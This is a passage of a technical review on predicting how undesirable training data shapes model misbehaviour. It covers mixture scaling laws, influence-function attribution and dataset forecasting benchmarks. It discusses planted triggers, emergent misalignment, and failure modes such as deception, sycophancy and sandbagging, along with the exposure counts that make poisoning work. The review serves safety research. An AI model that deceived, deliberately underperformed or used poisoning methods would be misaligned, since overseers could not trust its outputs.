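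To account for post-training, researchers can put every small model through the planned procedure and fit the law to the finished models. This takes little compute compared with pretraining, but small models may not respond to post-training as large ones do. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved models of 13 billion and 52 billion.

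The usual laws also ignore the order of the data. Shukor and colleagues assume that the mixture stays the same throughout training. Tice and colleagues found a difference between adding text about misaligned AI late in training and spreading it throughout, which a formula that contains only the overall proportions can't represent. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that re-estimates the effects of each source and adjusts the mixture during training, but it aims to reduce loss rather than change safety behavior.

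### Thresholds

Extrapolation fails if all the small runs fall below a threshold. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' legal models gave no malicious answers at any tested share of obviously wrong answers up to 50%. Any of the formulas here, fitted to those results, would predict zero at every share and miss the sharp rise that occurs by the time the share reaches 90%.

Decision trees can represent a sudden jump if the training runs they were fitted to include it. Outside the range of those runs, their predictions stay close to the nearest fitted results, so they won't predict a new jump there.

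The experiments on invented biographies suggest that model size can also hide a threshold. If the small models can't learn what the full-sized model will learn, running more of them would only make the wrong prediction look more certain.

### Small runs repeat data differently

A small run can mislead even when its mixture matches the full run exactly. If a source has *n* tokens and makes up a proportion *h* of a run of *T* tokens, the model passes through it

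*Th*/*n*

times. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of toxic text and plans to use it as 1% of a run of 1 trillion tokens. The full run would repeat the toxic text 100 times. A test run of 10 billion tokens at the same share would pass through it once.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied repetition in more than 2,000 runs that mixed a scarce source with plentiful general text. As repetition increased, loss on the scarce source first fell, then rose because the models began to memorize the training examples. The best number of passes over the scarce source grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. In the example above, the test run would make far fewer passes than the best number, and the full run would make far more.

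To include this effect, the researchers replaced the number of tokens in the scarce source with an effective amount:

*n* × [1 + *q*(1 − exp(−(*R* − 1)/*q*))]

Here *R* is the number of passes and *q* is a constant to fit. While *R* is small compared with *q*, each pass counts almost as much as new text. After many passes, the effective amount levels off at *n*(1 + *q*).

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested a simple correction, which is to shrink the scarce source by the same factor as the run. A test run one-sixteenth as long uses one-sixteenth of the source's documents, so *T* and *n* are both 16 times smaller and the number of passes stays the same. The developer in the example would use 1 million tokens of toxic text in the test run and repeat them 100 times.

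The researchers mixed Wikipedia articles with general web text and looked for the proportion that gave the lowest loss on Wikipedia. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, a single test at one-sixteenth of the full length missed the best proportion by 85 percentage points without the correction and by 10 points with it. For biomedical abstracts, the errors were 70 and 15 points.

The correction didn't always help. For a 30-million-parameter model, it increased the error on Wikipedia from 25 points to 55. For the largest model, running two uncorrected tests of different lengths and extending the trend between them worked about as well as using the correction. But those two tests used 19% of the full run's tokens, compared with about 6% for the single corrected test.

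For undesirable data, the correction matters most when the text comes from a limited collection, such as a forum archive or a set of synthetic documents. The correction keeps the share and the number of passes the same, but a shorter run still has fewer exposures in total. The number of exposures seems to decide whether a planted trigger works, so a developer worried about this attack could apply the correction perfectly and still get a falsely reassuring result.

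### The closest thing to a law for behavior

Canale notes that no law for alignment is comparable to the laws for loss, and proposes one based on model size. It gives the effort needed to bring a particular failure below a chosen rate as

effort = *aN*^α

where *N* is the size of the model. Canale estimated α for Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For risky stated preferences, it was 0.48, so a model ten times larger would need about three times as much corrective training. For false answers, it was −0.05, meaning that size made almost no difference. The results for sycophancy and for a planted trigger were inconclusive.

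Even these estimates may not extend to larger models. Between the largest model sizes, the effort grew faster than the overall exponents imply. Canale also proves that if the effort is a sum of several power laws, a fit to small models will underestimate how fast it grows in large ones.

This law describes how hard a failure is to correct, and it doesn't include the share of undesirable data as a variable. Halder and colleagues' formula does include the share, but it predicts damage to general language ability. *No Safe Dose* fitted a curve relating the share of unsafe training images to the rate of unsafe output, which is closer to what a developer needs. However, the paper studied image generators and did not test the curve at a share left out of the fit.

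People who tune safety data still run a grid of experiments. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports training models on 15 combinations of safety examples and examples meant to prevent unnecessary refusals. The researchers chose 1,200 of each after comparing the rates of unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. A grid like this finds a good setting for one model, but it doesn't predict results outside the combinations tested.

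### What these laws could plausibly predict

The safest use of data-mixture laws is to predict how a change in undesirable data would affect general ability. In a similar case, Ye and colleagues continued training a small model on its original data mixed with Python code. From four mixtures, they correctly predicted how much code they could add before the loss on the original data rose. A developer could use the same method to find how much toxic text a corpus can contain, or how much ordinary text a filter can remove, before the model's general ability noticeably declines.

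Loss on toxic text should also be predictable, and the ability to recognize such text may be too. In the OLMo-1B sweep, Li and colleagues found that toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text grew. A steady trend is much easier to extrapolate than a curve with a turning point, but someone would still need to check the prediction on a larger model.

Data-mixture laws may be able to predict toxicity in base models over a limited range. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, toxic output fell gradually enough to fit a simple curve as the toxicity filters became stricter. But the quality filters in the same study made models more toxic for reasons that the mixture proportions alone don't explain, so a mixture law could miss such effects.

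A fitted curve could help a developer estimate refusal rates, or toxicity after post-training, for shares of undesirable data that fall between those already tested on finished models. It shouldn't be trusted outside that range. Even within it, a mixture law is poorly suited to predicting emergent misalignment or the effects of planted triggers, because how often the behavior appears can depend on a cue in the prompt or on which examples the dataset contains, and the law has no variable for either.

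## Can influence functions show which examples matter and predict the effect of removing them?

A data-mixture law treats all the examples from one source as interchangeable, whereas an influence function scores each example by the estimated effect of giving it slightly more weight in training. Developers can use these scores to decide what to remove. When researchers have removed the top-scoring examples and retrained the model, those examples have often turned out to matter more than others. Nobody appears to have used the scores to predict how large the change would be.

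### The formula

Training looks for the parameters *θ* that minimize the average loss over *N* examples. Suppose one example *z* gets a little extra weight, *ε*. Training then minimizes

average loss(*θ*) + *ε* × *L*(*z*, *θ*)

where *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the loss on that example. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero, so the parameters must move until the two parts balance again. If they move by a small step d*θ*, the gradient of the average loss changes by *H* d*θ*. Here *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The balance is

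*H* d*θ* + ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) d*ε* = 0

where ∇ means "the gradient of". Solving for the step gives

d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

A behavior *f*(*θ*), such as the probability of a harmful answer, changes by its own gradient times this step:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

The negative gradient of the example's loss is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a parameter change, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where the rest of the data tightly constrains the parameters. The gradient of the behavior then converts the parameter change into a change in behavior. A positive influence means that giving the example more weight should increase the behavior.

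Each example normally has a weight of 1/*N*, so removing it means setting *ε* to −1/*N*. The predicted change is the influence multiplied by −1/*N*. For a group of examples, researchers add up the individual predictions.

This addition ignores interactions. If two examples teach the same thing, removing either one may change little, while removing both may change a lot.

### A worked example with a threshold

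Consider a model with one parameter and 100 data points, all equal to 0. The loss on a point *x* is ½(*x* − *θ*)², so the parameter that minimizes the average loss is the mean of the data. The Hessian is 1 and drops out of the formula. Suppose the model misbehaves at the rate

rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(*θ* − 0.4)))

This curve stays near zero until the mean approaches 0.4, then rises steeply. Its slope is 20 × rate × (1 − rate), so the influence of a point is

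20 × rate × (1 − rate) × (*x* − *θ*)

With the clean data, the mean is 0 and the misbehavior rate is 0.03%. Changing five of the points from 0 to 10 moves the mean to 0.5 and raises the misbehavior rate to 88%.

Influence computed at the clean model predicts almost none of this rise. The slope there is only 0.0067, so a shift of 0.5 in the mean gives a predicted rise of about 0.3 percentage points.

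Influence computed at the changed model fails in a different way. The slope there is 2.1, and each bad point lies 9.5 above the mean. The predicted effect of removing one bad point is therefore a drop in the rate of 2.1 × 9.5 / 100, or about 20 percentage points.

| Bad points removed | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 68% | 52% |
| 2 | 48% | 13% |
| 3 | 28% | 2% |
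| 4 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | −12% | 0.03% |

A rate cannot be negative. The formula predicts the parameter well, with a mean of 0.025 after all five removals when the true value is 0. The error comes from approximating a curve with a straight line.

The ranking, however, is perfect, since all five bad points have a large positive influence and every clean point has a slightly negative one. A method can therefore find the right examples and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing them.

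A low score can also be misleading. If ten points had changed instead of five, the rate would be almost 100% and the curve would be nearly flat. The formula would predict that removing all ten lowers the rate by about 0.01 percentage points, but the rate would actually fall to 0.03%.

One remedy is to predict the log odds of misbehavior, ln(rate/(1 − rate)), and convert the result back to a rate. In this example, the log odds equal 20(*θ* − 0.4), which is linear in *θ*, so the prediction from the clean model would be exactly 88%. A real model's log odds may not be linear. Ouyang and colleagues' legal models gave no malicious answers when obviously wrong answers made up 50% of their training data, but gave many at 90%. To predict that jump from the 50% model, a developer would need to measure a quantity that was already changing at 50% and know how it related to malicious answers.

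### Making the calculation affordable

The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Most researchers who keep the Hessian use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it assumes that the activations coming in are independent of the gradients coming back, so two small matrices can replace that layer's much larger part of the Hessian.

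For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact table would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 34 million in total. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along the main directions computed from the small tables. Roger Grosse and colleagues adapted the method to language models in 2023, and later work has built on their version.

Scoring training data with influence functions still takes a lot of computation. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimated that scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one H100 chip. Using lower-precision arithmetic and a 160-million-parameter model as a stand-in reduced this to 7.5 hours. At that rate, scoring the 500 billion pretraining tokens that Tice and colleagues used would take about 3,750 hours, almost a fifth of the computing time for one of Tice and colleagues'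 full training runs.

A method that takes less compute drops the Hessian and compares the gradient of the example with the gradient of the behavior. Researchers usually take the cosine between the two, so that examples with long gradients don't dominate. Jiao and colleagues found that methods based on cosines consistently beat those that kept the length, including EK-FAC, at detecting unsafe data. But a score that ignores length doesn't estimate the size of an effect. It can rank examples, but adding up the cosines for a group doesn't predict how much the behavior will change.

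To save memory, researchers also multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to far fewer numbers. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) reduced gradients to 8,192 dimensions in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. A random projection to *k* dimensions typically shifts the cosine similarity between two gradients by about 1/√*k*, or about 0.01 here, so it changes the ranking of examples little.

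Influence functions also need a gradient for the measure of behavior, and a judge's verdict on a written answer doesn't have one. Coalson and colleagues instead used the log-probability of known toxic completions. They averaged the gradients over many completions, which gives the same result as averaging the influence scores but takes much less computation.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* instead used a judge's scores to weight the gradients. The misaligned model answered each test question ten times, and the judge scored each answer. Each answer's weight was its score minus the average for that question, so aligned and misaligned answers had weights of opposite sign. This canceled features common to both, such as writing in English.

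### Bad career advice

That study, from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, is the most careful test of whether influence scores can separate more harmful examples from less harmful ones. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, using LoRA and one pass through the data. They asked the model 44 questions, sampled ten answers to each, and had a judge score each answer's alignment from 0 to 9. Answers that scored below 3 counted as misaligned.

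Researchers scored the training examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them, and retrained the model from scratch. They repeated each setting 12 times, using four starting points and three orderings of the data.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a classifier | about 45% |
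| Least harmful, according to a classifier | about 47% |

Each of these datasets contained only bad advice, and the five smaller ones were the same size, so neither the share nor the number of bad examples can explain the differences between those five. The smaller number of training steps doesn't explain the results either, because repeating some examples to keep the number of steps constant hardly changed them. Ranking the examples by length or training loss had little predictive value.

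Even without the worst fifth of the examples, training on the remaining 4,720 caused most of the misalignment, so a developer who cleaned a dataset this way would still have a badly misaligned model.

Training on small subsets produced larger differences. With 5% of the data, or 295 examples, misalignment ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples were selected. A random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. Training on 1% changed the model little, but repeating the most influential 1% to match the full number of training steps produced most of the misalignment seen with the full dataset. Repeating the least influential 1% in the same way barely raised the rate.

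They also divided the data into tenths by influence and trained on each separately. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised misalignment by about 20 points, and the least influential lowered it by about 20. Misalignment tended to fall across the whole range, though not at every step, so the scores were informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

Part of the difference seems to come from how well the models learned to give bad advice. Models trained only on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

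The answers with the highest influence scores were often absurd. One told a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. A low-scoring answer was merely unhelpful, recommending a beginner's Excel course to a business analyst with nine years' experience. A language model also rated the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and confidence. Wrong and overconfident answers tended to have more influence, but the correlations were only moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.

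This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. But Wang and colleagues compared whole datasets, while the EleutherAI team compared examples within one dataset, and some of those examples were hardly harmful.

The scores transferred only partly between models. The researchers repeated the test with gradient similarity on ten Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But scores from another model usually worked less well than the model's own.

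For bad car advice, rankings from most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the disagreement. Correlations were not clearly higher for pairs of models from the same family than for other pairs.

Coalson and colleagues got better results with stand-in models. They used scores from one model to detoxify another, with models ranging from 160 million to about 1 billion parameters, and it made little difference which model supplied the scores. Different models may process toxic words in much the same way, whereas the effect of bad career advice on unrelated questions may depend more on what a model has already learned.

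### Comparison with harmfulness classifiers

Instead of computing gradients, a developer could use a classifier to score each example. The career-advice experiment used WildGuard, an open model that detects harmful requests and answers. WildGuard rated every example as unsafe, so the researchers ranked the examples by its predicted probabilities. This was a hard test for a classifier because the dataset contained only bad advice.

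The next test was easier and used a dataset in which half the advice was good. WildGuard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random bad example above a random good one) of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing the fifth that WildGuard ranked highest, apparently because the bad examples in EK-FAC's fifth did more damage.

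Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmful requests. They took 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, and hid them among about 41,600 ordinary chats. In a second dataset, they hid 65 unsafe examples from XSTest. They also added more than 100 examples in which an assistant responded safely to a harmful request.

The researchers' first attempt at attribution worked poorly because most words in a long harmful answer are harmless and dilute the signal. To fix this, they used a classifier to pick out fewer than 200 possibly unsafe training examples, which people then checked. They ranked the training data by gradient similarity to the confirmed examples, removed the top 100, and retrained. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

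| Model and test | No removal | WildGuard | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ToxicChat | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, XSTest | 50% | 15% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ToxicChat | 90.0% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, XSTest | 100% | 20% | 15% |

Attribution did best in all four comparisons, but the ToxicChat test had only 30 requests and the XSTest one only 20. Its advantage over WildGuard was eight answers in total. Attribution also used human labels that WildGuard didn't have.

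On XSTest, WildGuard's top 100 included more of the labeled unsafe examples (89%, compared with 86% for attribution using Llama), but removing them left the model less safe than removing attribution's top 100. A better reason to use attribution is that it can look for problems no classifier was built to detect. In the same study, the researchers added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 that matched biographies with occupations. For Gemma, removing the 100 highest-scoring examples reduced a measure of bias from 0.08 to 0.02, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data. For Llama, it fell only from 0.16 to 0.14.

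Safe refusals reduced attribution performance much more in Jiao and colleagues' larger benchmark. It tested how well each method could find the unsafe examples in a set of 10,000 chats that contained fewer than 100 of them. The score, AUPRC, reflects both the share of flagged examples that are unsafe and the share of unsafe examples that are flagged. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score less than 0.01.

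| Method | Ordinary chats only | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard, another classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Activation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| EK-FAC, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Attribution methods often flagged the refusals as unsafe because they resembled the unsafe examples in style and subject. This mistake is especially serious because removing refusals could make the model less safe. Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that a gradient method ranked highest and retrained the models, which became safer.

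A third comparison favored reading the data. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and then retrained.

| Method | Bad examples left, of 6,000 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
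| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation change | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |

The judge, which read each example as dataset forecasts do, found nearly all the bad advice. EK-FAC removed more of it than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, although EK-FAC had the advantage in the career-advice mixture. So EK-FAC doesn't reliably pick out the most damaging examples.

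A classifier or judge is the better first choice when the harm is plain from the text. Attribution is more useful when all the examples look about equally bad, or when nobody knows what kind of example is responsible.

### Toxicity, preference data and concepts

Coalson and colleagues first tried the standard method on toxicity. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text, removed the most influential examples and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

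They then changed the method in three ways. They subtracted each example's influence on harmless completions, which removed credit for common words and punctuation. They scored individual tokens, since a long page may contain only one abusive sentence. They also kept the toxic tokens but reversed the sign of their loss, so that training made the model less likely to produce them.

With these changes, a 1-billion-parameter model produced at least one toxic output in 25 attempts on 6.5% of prompts, compared with 59.1% for the untreated model. Removing toxic text with a classifier lowered the figure to 35.7%. The treated model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 19 to about 22, meaning it predicted that text less well.

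This comparison doesn't show how much the influence scores contributed, because the text selected by the classifier was removed, while the tokens selected by influence were only penalized. A fairer test would penalize the tokens each method selected.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, studied a problem that nobody had deliberately introduced. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused if they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers compared the model's activations on compliant and refusing answers to 150 such requests and averaged the differences into a single direction, or probe. They then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers matched the probe.

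Many of the top-ranked pairs had a compliant answer marked as better than a refusal. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in math ability. The largest reduction, 84%, came from leaving out the data written by four of the 20 language models used to produce it.

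When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, the probe beat a gradient method and a language-model judge, but the other two methods did better at the smallest number of removals. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concept Influence* how probes like this relate to influence functions. They replaced the gradient of a particular answer with the gradient of the model's activity along a direction that represents a concept, such as "evil". Ignoring the Hessian and how parameter changes alter activations then reduces the influence function to the match between the concept direction and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.

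That gradient roughly follows the difference between the model's activations on the training answer and on the answer the model would have generated. Projecting this difference onto the concept direction gives a simple score. Leaving out the model's own answer makes the score simpler still, but may wrongly flag examples that match what the model already does and would change it little.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, 142 seconds with the difference and 57 seconds with the simplest score. In tests on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, removing the highest-scoring examples reduced "evil" answers in every setting. Concept Influence did best overall, and the faster scores matched ordinary influence functions in many settings.

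FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reports in its summary of *Concept Influence* that training on the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1%, while training on a subset chosen by influence produced a score of about 10%. A developer who tested only the full dataset could easily have missed the stronger effect of some of its examples.

The table compares six of the studies in which researchers retrained models after attribution.

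| Study | Checked against labeled bad examples? | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* | Yes, in one mixture | Misalignment followed the ranking |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | Removal reduced harmful compliance and gender bias |
| Jiao and colleagues | Yes | Removal made models safer |
| Coalson and colleagues | No | Removal helped little, penalizing tokens helped a lot |
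| Goodfire | No | Removal and label swaps reduced harmful compliance |
| Kowal and colleagues | Yes | Removal reduced "evil" answers |

All six studies ranked training examples, but none appears to have predicted how much behavior would change and then compared that prediction with the change after retraining.

### Doubts about large models

The influence-function formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change in the training examples' weight is tiny. Developers usually stop fine-tuning after a few passes over the data, and removing a fifth of the data isn't a tiny change. Kowal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which large influence scores corresponded to negligible changes in a language model's behavior.

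In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by how much each should strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then took the top and bottom 2.5% and either deleted those examples or doubled their weight.

The effects were unstable, not reliably larger than those of random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights produced no consistent dose-response curve.

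Refusal of harmful requests showed the same problem. Luo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 for safety on HarmBench with no examples deleted. The formula predicts that deleting examples that support refusal should lower the score and deleting those that work against it should raise it. Deleting either supposed group lowered the score to 0.825.

Luo and colleagues argue that the scores are still useful for choosing which examples to change. Rewriting the answers in the supposedly supportive examples to comply with requests lowered the HarmBench score to 0.416, while doing the same to random examples lowered it only to 0.631. On another test, WildJailbreak, the two selections gave nearly the same result (0.334 and 0.346), so the advantage wasn't consistent. Rewriting the answers as refusals made the model safer on several tests but also made it refuse many more harmless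 requests.

This reply supports using influence functions to choose examples, but not to predict the effect of removing them. Rewriting examples adds a new training signal, whereas the formula estimates the effect of giving the original examples more or less weight. Goodfire's swapped labels and Coalson and colleagues' penalty, which both worked better than removal, also add a new signal.

Some behaviors may not depend on any small set of examples. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo model on about 25,000 varied examples and looked for the sources of behaviors such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples generally worked no better than removing random ones, whichever attribution method they used. Training only on coding problems still produced many of these behaviors.

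The language-model judge also failed on these habits, so the failure isn't specific to influence functions. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already learned most of the habits and that almost any assistant data brought them out. Refusal was the main exception, because removing the right examples did reduce it.

That exception fits Goodfire's success with harmful compliance. Luo and colleagues failed with refusal, perhaps partly because they deleted only 2.5% of the data, while the other two teams removed at least 8%. If many examples produce the same behavior, deleting a few will have little effect, however well they are chosen.

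Critics have also suspected that influence scores mostly reflect shared words. Kowal and colleagues describe experiments in which word matching traced facts to their sources as well as influence methods did. Jiao and colleagues addressed this by changing names in the training text, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so that shared words no longer revealed the source. For Llama-3.2-1B, the top 50 results from word matching then contained 24% of the supporting examples, compared with 58% for gradient similarity. So influence scores can detect more than shared words, at least for facts.

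Small targeted tests give some further support. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) traced how 200 fine-tuning examples affected refusal in a 3-billion-parameter model. Retraining without the examples that mainly changed unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on all the examples.

### From one slope to a full curve

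Nobody seems to have predicted a full dose-response curve with influence functions. An influence function estimates the slope of the curve at a given share of undesirable data. If the curve bends, as the OLMo-1B toxicity curve did, a single slope can't show where.

In principle, a developer could measure the slope at several shares and add up the predicted changes between those shares. In the one-parameter example, measuring the slope at each number of bad points from zero to five and averaging neighboring slopes gives a predicted rise of 86 percentage points, close to the true 88.

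But this requires a trained model at each share, and a developer who has those models can test how they behave. The slopes would be worth the extra computing mainly for showing which examples are responsible. Influence scores would save training runs only if scores from one or two models could predict behavior at shares nobody had trained on. Luo and colleagues' erratic results with different weights suggest they can't yet do this reliably.

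Checking such predictions also takes a lot of compute. The standard test compares predicted and actual effects across many subsets of the data, and Jiao and colleagues note that even its approximate version takes hundreds of retraining runs. This may be feasible for fine-tuning small models, but for pretraining it would use far more compute than the bad training run the developer hoped to avoid.

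## Can misbehavior be forecast from a dataset before training on it?

A data-mixture law requires a series of training runs, and influence scores are most useful after a model has trained on the data. A developer deciding whether to use a dataset would like an estimate before any training. In 2026, researchers published several methods for making such an estimate. The best-tested one ranks risky cases much better than chance, but nobody has tested it on datasets where between zero and 10% of the data is undesirable.

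### When a failure counts as having emerged

Chen and colleagues built AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning would make a model worse in a particular way. Each question combines one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes. The failure modes include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of being accurate) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

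Ten of the datasets each show one failure in one field, such as an assistant that praises flawed business plans or invents medical statistics. GPT-4o wrote the answers in these datasets, and GPT-5 kept only those that showed the failure but would probably not be flagged by a safety reviewer. Six other datasets contain verified factual answers. The remaining 16 come from two public collections of chats and instructions, Dolci and UltraChat. The researchers added examples of a failure to ten of those 16, so that the examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

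The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, each with four answers, one of them misaligned. Each model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. The researchers counted a failure as having "emerged" if the rate of misaligned answers rose enough to pass two tests.

The rise had to be statistically significant when the researchers compared the same questions before and after. With 200 questions, a rise of only half a percentage point can pass this test, so it also had to exceed

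*μ* + *Kσ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the change in the same failure when the same model trains on the six factual datasets. The researchers set *K* separately for each model so that harmless training would pass no more than about 5% of the time.

### Four signals

To make the forecast, an AI agent, GPT-5, first examines the dataset using sampling and search tools. It typically reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns and how common they are. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the report and some of the examples, then scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data pushes a model toward a given failure. The researchers average five of these scores.

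A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability, combines the result with three other signals.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | How often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs | +0.96 |
| *γ* | The dataset's coherence score for this failure | −0.50 |
| *B* | The dataset's highest coherence score for any failure | +2.40 |
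| *b* | How often the model picks the misaligned answer before fine-tuning | −0.19 |

Each signal enters as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. The forecast is

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

*z* = −1.97 + 0.96*α* − 0.50*γ* + 2.40*B* − 0.19*b*

If every signal is average, the forecast is 12%. If *γ* and *B* are both one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%, and if both are one below, it falls to 2%.

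*B* is the largest of the *γ* scores, so *B* and *γ* are highly correlated (0.97), and the regression divides one effect between them. The negative weight on *γ* therefore doesn't mean that data aimed at a failure makes the failure less likely. Leaving out either variable makes almost no difference to accuracy.

The large weight on *B* is consistent with the breadth of emergent misalignment. Across the datasets, *B* correlated at 0.79 with how often the various failures emerged.

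### Results on stronger models

Chen and colleagues fitted the regression to results from the 12 least capable models and tested it on the other five, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They also used none of the nine test datasets in the fit. Developers are in a similar position, because they have plenty of results from older models and none from the next one.

The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases. The table shows how well different forecasters ranked those cases above the others.

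| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Regression on the four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Three frontier models, given results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| 17 frontier models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Each test model, forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |

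AUROC measures only ranking. To check the probabilities themselves, the researchers used the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25. The regression scored 0.134. A harder comparison is a forecaster that always gives the true overall frequency, 22%, which would score about 0.173. The regression's error is therefore about 23% lower than that of someone who knows only how common failures are.

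GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206 with the same four signals, which is worse than always predicting 22%. It could rank the cases but gave poor probabilities. The comparison with the regression is slightly unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the prompts described the rule for emergence but not each model's numerical floor, while the regression learned from outcomes that reflected those floors.

The forecast's usefulness depends on what the developer wants to compare. Predicting from how often each failure occurred in earlier runs, without reading the data, gives an AUROC of 0.713. But this prediction is the same for every dataset, so it can't show which of two datasets is more likely to cause deception. When datasets are compared on a single failure mode, it scores 0.500, which is no better than guessing. The full regression scores 0.792, so reading the data is worthwhile for this comparison.

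Reading the data does not improve predictions for comparisons within a single dataset, where the regression scores 0.841 with or without the two coherence scores. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their method as an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with only a weak adjustment for the model. This is a limitation because up to 40% of the variation in their fitting data came from differences in how particular models responded to particular datasets.

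The main result also holds for other choices of test models. When the researchers divided the models and datasets at random 200 times, the median AUROC was 0.82, and individual divisions ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### What the forecasts show about small shares

The benchmark provides little evidence about the shares that developers usually face. The lowest nonzero share was 10%, or 100 examples. Every dataset had 1,000 examples, so the share and number of undesirable examples always rose together.

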